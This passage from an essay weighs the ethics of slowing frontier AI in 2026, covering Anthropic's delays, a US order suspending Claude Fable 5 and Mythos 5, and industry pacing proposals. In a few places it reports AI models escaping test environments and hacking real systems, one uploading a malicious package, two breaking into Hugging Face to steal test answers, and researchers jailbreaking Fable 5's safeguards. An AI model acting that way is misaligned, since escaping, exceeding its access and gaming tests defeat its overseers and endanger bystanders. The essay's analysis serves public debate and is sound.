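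Whether a delay of 2 to 3 days is small depends on what is at stake. If superintelligence would prevent all of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths, delaying it by three days would mean about 510,000 more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so in a simple count of deaths the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 16,000, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely.

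The size of an effect doesn't determine what kind of act produced it. A poisoner whose victim had three days left to live has still killed him. Someone on a riverbank who keeps his life preserver while five other people throw theirs has still declined to help, even if his choice makes no difference to the swimmer. Replaceability affects how much harm follows from an act, and so how strong a complaint anyone has about it, but it doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it.

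The fact that other developers would do the same thing is also a better excuse for stopping than for going ahead. A patient has little to complain about if one company withholds a cure that three others will sell her, but a man who pushes a swimmer under water can't excuse himself by saying that someone else was about to do it.

The best defense of a company that keeps building is that its replacement would be more dangerous. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly, but only about 60% if anyone else in the race does. On those estimates, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40% if Anthropic stopped.

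Suppose a lorry full of unstable explosives will cross a town whatever anyone does. A careful driver has a 20% chance of blowing up the town, and a reckless one has a 40% chance. If the careful driver takes the wheel, the residents might well thank her, even though she is endangering them. Someone who holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it can accept her driving, because the people at risk would choose her.

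The weak point of the argument is the phrase "whatever anyone does". Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices push other companies to match them, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If the lorry is leaving early because two drivers are competing for the job, the residents owe the careful one much less gratitude. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether it is right to build such a technology more safely than one's competitors, but he thinks that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

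A company could also pause to test whether its rivals would carry on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a laboratory stops frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would lose some time, but not its place in the industry. Anthropic's delay also moves staff to safety work, but it depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety rather than on what competitors do, and much of the company's capabilities research continues.

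### Sparing the bystanders

A company that stops building AI also stops exposing people to danger, so "failing to help" describes only part of what it does. Similarly, a driver who brakes in thick fog may get a sick passenger to hospital late, but it would be odd to describe her only as failing to help the passenger, because she is also braking to avoid hitting people on the road ahead.

This second half means that a company whose work puts bystanders at serious risk has to explain why it continues. If stopping only withheld help, the company might instead be expected to explain why it stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, likewise thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He is answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised the slogan "stop unilaterally and raise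 awareness", or SURA.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the alternative that Alexander wants to keep open, in which the good companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same plan as an openly nationalist race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". That belief may be true of one company, but bystanders have no particular reason to take the company's word for it. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

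If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone and criminals had used it to attack hospitals, the criminals would have done the harm with a tool Anthropic supplied. Supplying the tool is less bad than carrying out the attack, but worse than leaving a hospital's software unrepaired. The restricted release and the pause for better filters both reduce the risk that criminals will use Anthropic's models in this way.

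An escaped model is more like a microbe that leaks from a laboratory, because it can harm people without a human attacker. Johnson reports that during the summer, models from several companies got out of their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Gangwar mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Pausing general release does not prevent a model from escaping during internal testing or being stolen. Limiting internal use and delaying training until security has improved do more to reduce those dangers.

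### Too little, or too convenient?

Critics who think Anthropic did too little mostly object to the risk it still imposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if nothing happened during them. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same.

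Lifland is more favourable and calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had similarly welcomed earlier controls and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but said more was needed.

The pace of Anthropic's work supports these critics. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research group METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included a six-week halt to all progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old rate.

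But Häggström's principle is hard to accept without exceptions. If the commenter's figures of 80% and 60% were right and nobody would ever follow Anthropic's example, stopping permanently would make everyone less safe. Häggström's objection is more convincing against a company that has not tried a longer pause to see who follows.

Other critics suspect the restraint serves Anthropic's own interests. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, after a flotation that raised $81 billion. The announcement came 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had pointed to similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing for the flotation.

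The rise in the shares is weak evidence of a selfish motive. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption spread over the same weekend and may have moved the price too. Investors may also value a company that looks trustworthy, which is roughly how Amodei's Race to the Top is meant to work. Even a selfish motive would not change how Anthropic's actions affected other people.

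Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post raised a more damaging suspicion, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up nothing and there was no restraint to classify. A third commenter thought a public lie of this kind would be too risky, since an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders may not have to rely on an employee coming forward, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access much like an employee's. These evaluators could ask whether a run was really scheduled for November.

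## The US order to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, before Anthropic chose its own delays in November, the US government made a similar decision for it. On 9 June the company launched two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to use in defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either version, and that night Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

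### The order and the two accounts of it

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it on Thursday 11 June. On Friday, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m., and the models were offline by 10 p.m.

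Lutnick used export-control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home countries. It therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, apart from permanent residents.

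Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets his department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) presents that risk as the government's reason. But Lutnick gave no facts to support it.

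Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the weakness narrow and argued that other public models could do the same things. It warned that new releases would essentially stop if the government treated every developer this way. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

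According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that officials then issued the order "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

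Access came back in two stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to its new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded the government.

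### The same benefit, withheld by someone else

A hospital that wanted help finding flaws in its software might have been unable to get it in April, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and again in June, because of Lutnick's order. The methods were also similar. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government's list of approved users mirrored Anthropic's staged release.

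But in April Anthropic was deciding what to do with its own model, and the people it excluded had never had access. In June the state interrupted a service that people were already using and that the supplier wanted to continue. The state had neither built the service nor paid for it. By McMahan's tests, it therefore did harm to anyone who suffered from the interruption, and on Barry and Øverland's view it enabled harm.

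Anthropic's willingness to keep offering the models is a large part of the difference. If the company had already decided to take Fable 5 down that weekend, the order would have taken nothing from users, and only Anthropic could have complained about being threatened. Because Anthropic wanted to continue, the order overrode the one decision keeping the service available. It also left the company only a few hours to warn customers who depended on the models, which is less notice than it would normally owe them.

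Officials can also reason with a willing supplier. If they had shown Anthropic their evidence and asked for a week's pause, and Anthropic had agreed, users would have lost a week of access, but the decision and most of the responsibility for it would have been Anthropic's. A demand with a 90-minute deadline is a poor substitute for that conversation. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at Anthropic said the company had heard nothing specific about the threat. If officials did explain the threat and Anthropic dismissed their concerns, coercion is easier to justify, because a milder method had failed.

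The suspension order also made later restraint less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such arrangements, so in principle OpenAI could have refused. But refusing was harder because the government had just shut down a competitor's product. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could reasonably complain to the government as well as to OpenAI.

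### Who cut off the American users?

Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but Anthropic cut off their access too because it had no reliable way to tell who was American. It is therefore unclear whether the state or the company is responsible for what those users lost.

Suppose an official orders a ferry operator to stop carrying foreigners immediately or face prison. The operator cannot check nationality on the quay, so she stops running the ferry, and the islanders miss their hospital appointments. It is natural to blame the official, on the view that people who make threats take on responsibility for whatever the threatened person can be expected to do to comply.

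The rival view is that a later free choice breaks the causal chain between the threat and the result. If a shop that may not sell alcohol to children stops selling it altogether to avoid checking ages, its adult customers should blame the shop, not the licensing law. Anthropic might look like this shop, since Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* describes the company as shutting the model off for everyone "rather than carving out a subset".

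The main difference between the ferry operator and the shopkeeper is that the shopkeeper had a narrower way to comply. Anthropic seems not to have had one on the night of 12 June. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners living in America. Anthropic had begun asking a small subset of users for identity documents, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* explains that most states' driving licences do not show citizenship and that foreigners can get them. Passports do show it, but the company could not have collected and checked millions of them in an evening.

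On both views, the state is therefore responsible for the first few days. A choice with no lawful alternative is not free in the sense needed to break the causal chain.

The two views may assign responsibility differently for the later period. By the second week, Anthropic could perhaps have given access to Americans who uploaded a passport, or to agencies that vouched for their staff. This would have been easiest for Mythos 5, which had few users, all known to the company. If such a scheme was workable and Anthropic did not try it, the company is responsible for part of the remaining loss on the second view. On the first view, the state may still be to blame, because anyone could have predicted that a company facing prosecution would be overcautious. If, to use invented numbers, 10 million foreigners had tried to get in and the checks had wrongly admitted 0.1% of them, Anthropic would have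 broken the order 10,000 times.

The terms of 26 June suggest that a narrower way was hard to find even after two weeks. Lutnick exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement rather than asking the organisations to separate their American staff from the others. If the government gave up on sorting people by nationality inside a hundred or so organisations, it can hardly blame Anthropic for not doing it with the general public.

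The state's position is weaker still if it wanted the full shutdown. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude* presumes that officials knew what the order would lead to in the short term. Stronger evidence is that they had told Anthropic that afternoon to take the models down, at least if it could not fix them, and had not mentioned an exception for Americans. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order probably singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If officials wanted a full shutdown and limited the order to foreigners only for that reason, they cannot fairly say that Anthropic overreacted by shutting the models down for everyone.

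The administration's best reply is that Anthropic brought the order on itself. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the weakness or pause access. That may be true, and if Anthropic was careless about a real danger, it shares responsibility for the length of the shutdown. But a pause would also have cut off American users, at least for a while, and nobody has shown that Anthropic could have fixed the weakness within 90 minutes.

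So the state bears most of the responsibility for what American users lost, and Anthropic bears some only if it passed up a workable way to restore their access or ignored a serious warning. One customer, Legion LegalTech, drew a similar conclusion. The Californian company, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government and not Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Over-compliance explains only part of Legion's loss, though, because the order did cover some of its developers, who are Canadians working from Canada.

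### Whether it was lawful and whether it was justified

Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had the power he used. Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public. Lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without ever receiving the model. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

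The department could answer that access sometimes gives the technology away, since a rival can train a copy of a model on that model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the regulations do not count a mere possibility of extracting technology as a release. The power concerning military intelligence also applies to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off British users. The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered foreign employees who worked directly with the model's weights.

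Whether the order was justified is a separate question from whether it was legal. If Congress had already passed the bill on remote access, the order would have been on much safer legal ground, but it would still have been unjustified if the weakness gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. If criminals had been about to use Fable 5 to disable hospitals that weekend, stopping them would have been right even if Lutnick had cited the wrong statute, much as a passer-by may break a window to reach someone in a fire. Legality does affect legitimacy, because officials have only the powers that the law gives them. The company would have a stronger complaint if the order exceeded those powers, though patients in those hospitals would have little reason to object.

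The public evidence does not show a danger large enough to justify more than a short pause. Anthropic reports that weaker models already on sale could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If so, removing Fable 5 protected hardly anyone. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

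The government may have known more than it disclosed. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would have been a serious reason to restrict Mythos, which a few organisations had, but a much weaker reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic says that officials never raised this suspicion when discussing Fable 5 with the company.

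### What the state owed

Urgency excuses a government from giving full reasons and holding a hearing before it acts, but it is a much weaker excuse for not doing so afterwards. For example, an officer can clear a railway station after a bomb threat without proving that there is a bomb. The officer must then have the station searched, and passengers are entitled to a better explanation on the third day than in the first minute.

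Secrecy can also be legitimate, since publishing a way around a safeguard would help the people the government fears. But that does not justify hiding the method from Anthropic, which had to fix the safeguard, and officials can still show the evidence to a judge or to members of Congress in confidence. Users did not need the technical details to judge whether the government had the right kind of reason. The government could at least have told the public in general terms what the danger was and what would end the order, which is roughly what Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) recommended.

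Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a good list of the missing information (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the facts behind the finding of risk and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem before the order, what the criteria for lifting it were, and who would decide. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. Anthropic needed most of these answers on the first night, because it could not meet conditions it had not been told about.

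Secrecy also makes the government's motives more important. A spiteful order can still protect the public, but outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to rely on officials' good faith. They had reason to doubt it here. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a judge condemned the Pentagon's measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling does not show that Lutnick acted out of spite, but it is a good reason not to take such orders on trust.

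Independent review would reduce the need for trust. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so a company's request for a licence received more scrutiny than the government's decision to require one. Even if there was no time for such a review on Friday, the departments could have done it the following week. A court could also have reviewed the order, but the government withdrew it a week after Legion sued.

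The order had no end date either. The Cambridge council had to vote again to extend its moratorium beyond three months, so the council had to show that the pause should continue. Because the US order applied "until further notice", Anthropic had to persuade officials to let it resume. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that even after the partial release of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He could have acted just as fast on 12 June with an order that lapsed after seven days unless he renewed it with reasons. The shutdown turned out to be much shorter than the one in Cambridge, but a company like Legion, deciding on 13 June whether to rebuild its product around another model, could not have known that.

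## AI companies ask to be bound: the pacing proposals of 2026

Anthropic objected when the US government suspended its models in June. But that summer it and some of its competitors were also asking governments to help them slow down, and by November its chief executive had outlined a federal law. A company that asked for a rule can hardly complain that it is being coerced, but the rule also affects other people, including patients who want new treatments and developers who never asked for it.

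### From a mechanism to a law

In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on who should control the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to develop a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development. Each laboratory would need to verify that its rivals had stopped, because otherwise a less cautious one could pull ahead in secret. The day before Anthropic published its proposal, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules.

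Under Anthropic's plan, a pause would get much of its authority from the developers who agreed to it, whereas OpenAI's position would allow a government to impose one on developers who disagreed. OpenAI's position is easier to defend in principle, since the pace of AI affects many people outside the industry. But it also gives a company a convenient reason not to slow down until a government acts.

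On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

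The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist signed it too, but on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". So even a senior employee's signature does not show that the company agrees.

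On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In January he had thought a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Puel writes that Amodei now called for a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

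Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support the same day.

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI in general. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they promise four layers of controls and audits:

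- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Zuckerberg could sign the Accord without changing his mind about slowing down. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as only "morally binding". The signatories did add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. When asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump answered that the chief executives "love" America, according to Kanchwala (2026)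 in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". In November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delays, he outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier AI development more generally. He still rejected a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

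The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to build better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, whereas his company, Anthropic, has adopted only 14 days on its own.

### Why a company may want a rule it will not follow alone

This gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy. The table uses invented numbers for two hypothetical companies, A and B, each of which can slow down or race. A's result comes first, and a higher number is better for the company.

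| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. So whatever B does, A does better by racing, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the laboratories.

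A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem if there is no penalty for breaking it, because racing against a slow rival still brings 4 instead of 3. Suppose a law imposes a fine worth *f* on any company that races. Racing then brings 4 − *f* against a slow rival and 1 − *f* against a fast one, so any fine above 1 makes slowing the better choice in both cases. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be above 2. Both companies have reason to support such a law, and if it works, neither pays the fine. Anthropic's two different waiting periods fit this pattern, since two weeks may be about as long as it thinks it can wait if its rivals don't wait at all.

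Companies can sometimes keep to a slowdown without a state to enforce it. If they face the same choice repeatedly, A can slow down for as long as B does and race permanently once B cheats. By cheating, B gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that each round is followed by another, B can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later rounds, so it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating when *p* is above one third. But A has to notice the cheating, which is why verification matters so much to Anthropic's plan. B must also believe there will be a later round, and a company whose models were about to start building their own successors might instead think it could win the race outright.

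The numbers could also be too pessimistic. If both companies really fear a catastrophe, racing against a slow rival might be worth only 2 to A instead of 4. Then A would slow down as long as it was sure that B would too, and the companies would need inspectors more than fines. The July letter fits this version at least as well, because its signatories asked for tools, not penalties. How much coercion a slowdown needs depends on how tempted the companies would be to cheat a partner that kept its word, and they have an obvious interest in understating that temptation.

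### A third company that prefers to race

A third company, C, is behind the others and thinks they exaggerate the danger. Like A and B in the first table, C does better by racing, whatever the others do. The important difference is that C also prefers a race among all three to a slowdown by all three.

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B slow, C races | 0 | 0 | 5 |
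| All three slow | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A and B need the state to stop C, because a binding agreement between only the two of them would leave them with nothing while C raced ahead. If the state enforces a slowdown on everyone, A and B each go from 1 to 3, while C falls from 3 to 2. Enforcement gives A and B the slowdown they wanted and imposes it on C against its wishes.

The total rises from 5 to 8, but that doesn't answer C's objection that it is worse off. A and B could compensate C for its loss and still come out ahead, and C might then agree. But paying a competitor not to compete is what cartels do. The payment would also reward C for being willing to put other people at risk.

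Meta may be something like C, judging by what Zuckerberg said in July. The economist Christian Catalini raised a harder case when he asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. An American law has much less power over a company in China, so A and B could still get the zeros in the second row even if the law worked perfectly in the United States.

Neither table includes patients or bystanders. Two bakeries that want to fix the price of bread could have the same payoffs as A and B. Both would do well if they kept their prices high, but each would be tempted to undercut the other. If the state enforced their agreement, the bakers would benefit and everyone else would pay more for bread. So the prisoner's dilemma explains why companies want a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good for anyone else.

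The danger that AI poses to bystanders would make a slowdown different from price-fixing. The companies' requests are some evidence of that danger. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously. Many of the July signatories know the technology well and stand to profit from it. But competitors in other industries can also agree sincerely, so Congress would still need evidence from people who do not work for the AI companies.

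### What consent changes

Coercion is easier to justify to people who asked for it, because it helps them do what they had decided to do. If a woman gives a friend her car keys before a party and tells him not to return them until morning, she has little reason to complain when he refuses to hand them over at midnight. A company that asked for a waiting period is in much the same position when an official enforces it.

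But her consent covers only what she asked for, so it does not allow the friend to sell the car. Likewise, Anthropic's support for a statutory power to block unsafe releases was not consent to the sudden order it received in June. The companies' consent is also conditional. A asked for a rule that applies to B as well. If a state enforced the rule only against A, A would be left with nothing, which is what A wanted the rule to prevent.

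Companies can also change their minds. David Baltimore signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and three years later complained about the Cambridge ordinance. The woman's friend can reasonably trust what she said when she was sober over what she says at midnight. A legislature can't dismiss a company's second thoughts so easily, because the company may have learned that the danger is smaller than it feared. The state may still be right to enforce the rule, but it can no longer claim to be doing what the company wants.

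A company's consent might even determine whether the state does harm to patients or merely allows it, so a single law could do both. McMahan lets one person withdraw aid on another's behalf, as when a second firefighter from the same team moves the net. If A asks the state to hold it back, officials arguably act for the company that owns the aid, so they merely allow the deaths of any patients whom A's system would have saved. When the same officials hold back C, which wants to go ahead, they do harm to any patients whom C's system would have saved.

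That is hard to accept from the patients' point of view. Suppose two people on a riverbank each have a life preserver, and they ask a guard to stop either of them from throwing one. Later a swimmer gets into trouble and one of the owners changes his mind, but the guard holds him back. The owner's earlier request hardly seems to weaken the swimmer's complaint against the guard, since she never agreed to it. But if throwing the preserver might capsize a boat full of children, the guard has a reason he can give to her as well as to the owner.

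The state needs the same kind of reason to stop C. If C's work would put bystanders at serious risk, C has no right to go ahead, and its refusal to consent matters little. If the work is safe, the state can't justify stopping C just because A and B want it to. Their consent therefore settles little beyond their own complaints.

### From public pressure to law

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would be told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers would resume only after the danger had been investigated and the models met certain safety thresholds. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme would pause work only after a model failed a test.

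The paper describes four versions, which form a scale from private choice to state command.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Effect on a developer that never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It chooses to, perhaps under public pressure | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other developers | Public pressure |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | Public pressure |
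| Law | The law requires it | The same legal duty as everyone else |

Coercion can begin before the last row. Alaga and Schuett note that developers who make legally binding commitments might be liable under contract for breaking them. A court would then enforce the promise, but only against companies that had made it. This arrangement is attractive to anyone who cares about consent, because it holds A and B to their word and leaves C alone. But A and B have little reason to sign if C will keep racing.

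Antitrust law is relevant to the second version. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually hurt customers, and a pact among the leading AI companies to hold back their best models could look a lot like the bakers' pact. If each company decides by itself to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law a major obstacle to their scheme. They suggest that a third party, such as a shared auditor, could avoid some of this problem by notifying the developers when a model fails.

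In the fourth version, the companies are obeying a statute and need no agreement with each other. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. Although antitrust law exists to protect customers, it therefore encourages companies to ask the state to restrain everyone rather than restrain only themselves. Congress could create a narrow exemption for safety pauses, but someone outside the industry would have to check that a pause was really about safety.

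Anthropic's 14-day wait belongs in the first row of the table. The Accord is harder to place because the companies made their promises together and agreed to use outside auditors, but each company has its own auditor and no company has to pause because of a test result. Amodei's November principles belong in the last row. So does the superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, though it would restrict much more.

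Even a pause that every developer had agreed to would need a good explanation for users. Alaga and Schuett want developers to restrict access to models already on the market if they resemble one that has failed. A clinic could lose a system that had passed every test because another developer's system had not. This might be reasonable for a short time, as an airline might ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. But it depends on a good account of which models are similar, which the paper leaves open.

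### "They could just stop"

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded bluntly to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The first table shows why someone might sincerely want a general slowdown but not stop alone, though it doesn't show that continuing is permissible.

Someone who thinks taxes should be higher does not have to send the government extra money while other people keep theirs. But a factory owner who wants a ban on dumping poison in the river can't keep dumping until the ban passes, even if his competitors do. The taxpayer only fails to help, while the factory owner does harm. Sinofsky's complaint is weak if an AI company that races is like the taxpayer, but the company is more like the factory owner if its models endanger bystanders. The July signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control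 it, which puts their position uncomfortably close to the factory owner's.

A company can do a lot to restrain itself without stopping completely, even if stopping would hand the lead to someone more reckless. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. If Anthropic can wait 14 days by itself, it is fair to ask why it can't wait 20. A company's request for a law is more convincing if the company is already doing as much as it reasonably can alone.

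David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, drew a more reassuring conclusion from the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They may be, but A's sense of responsibility does nothing to restrain C. And if A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will find their promises hard to keep as long as breaking them carries little penalty.

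### Who should write the rule

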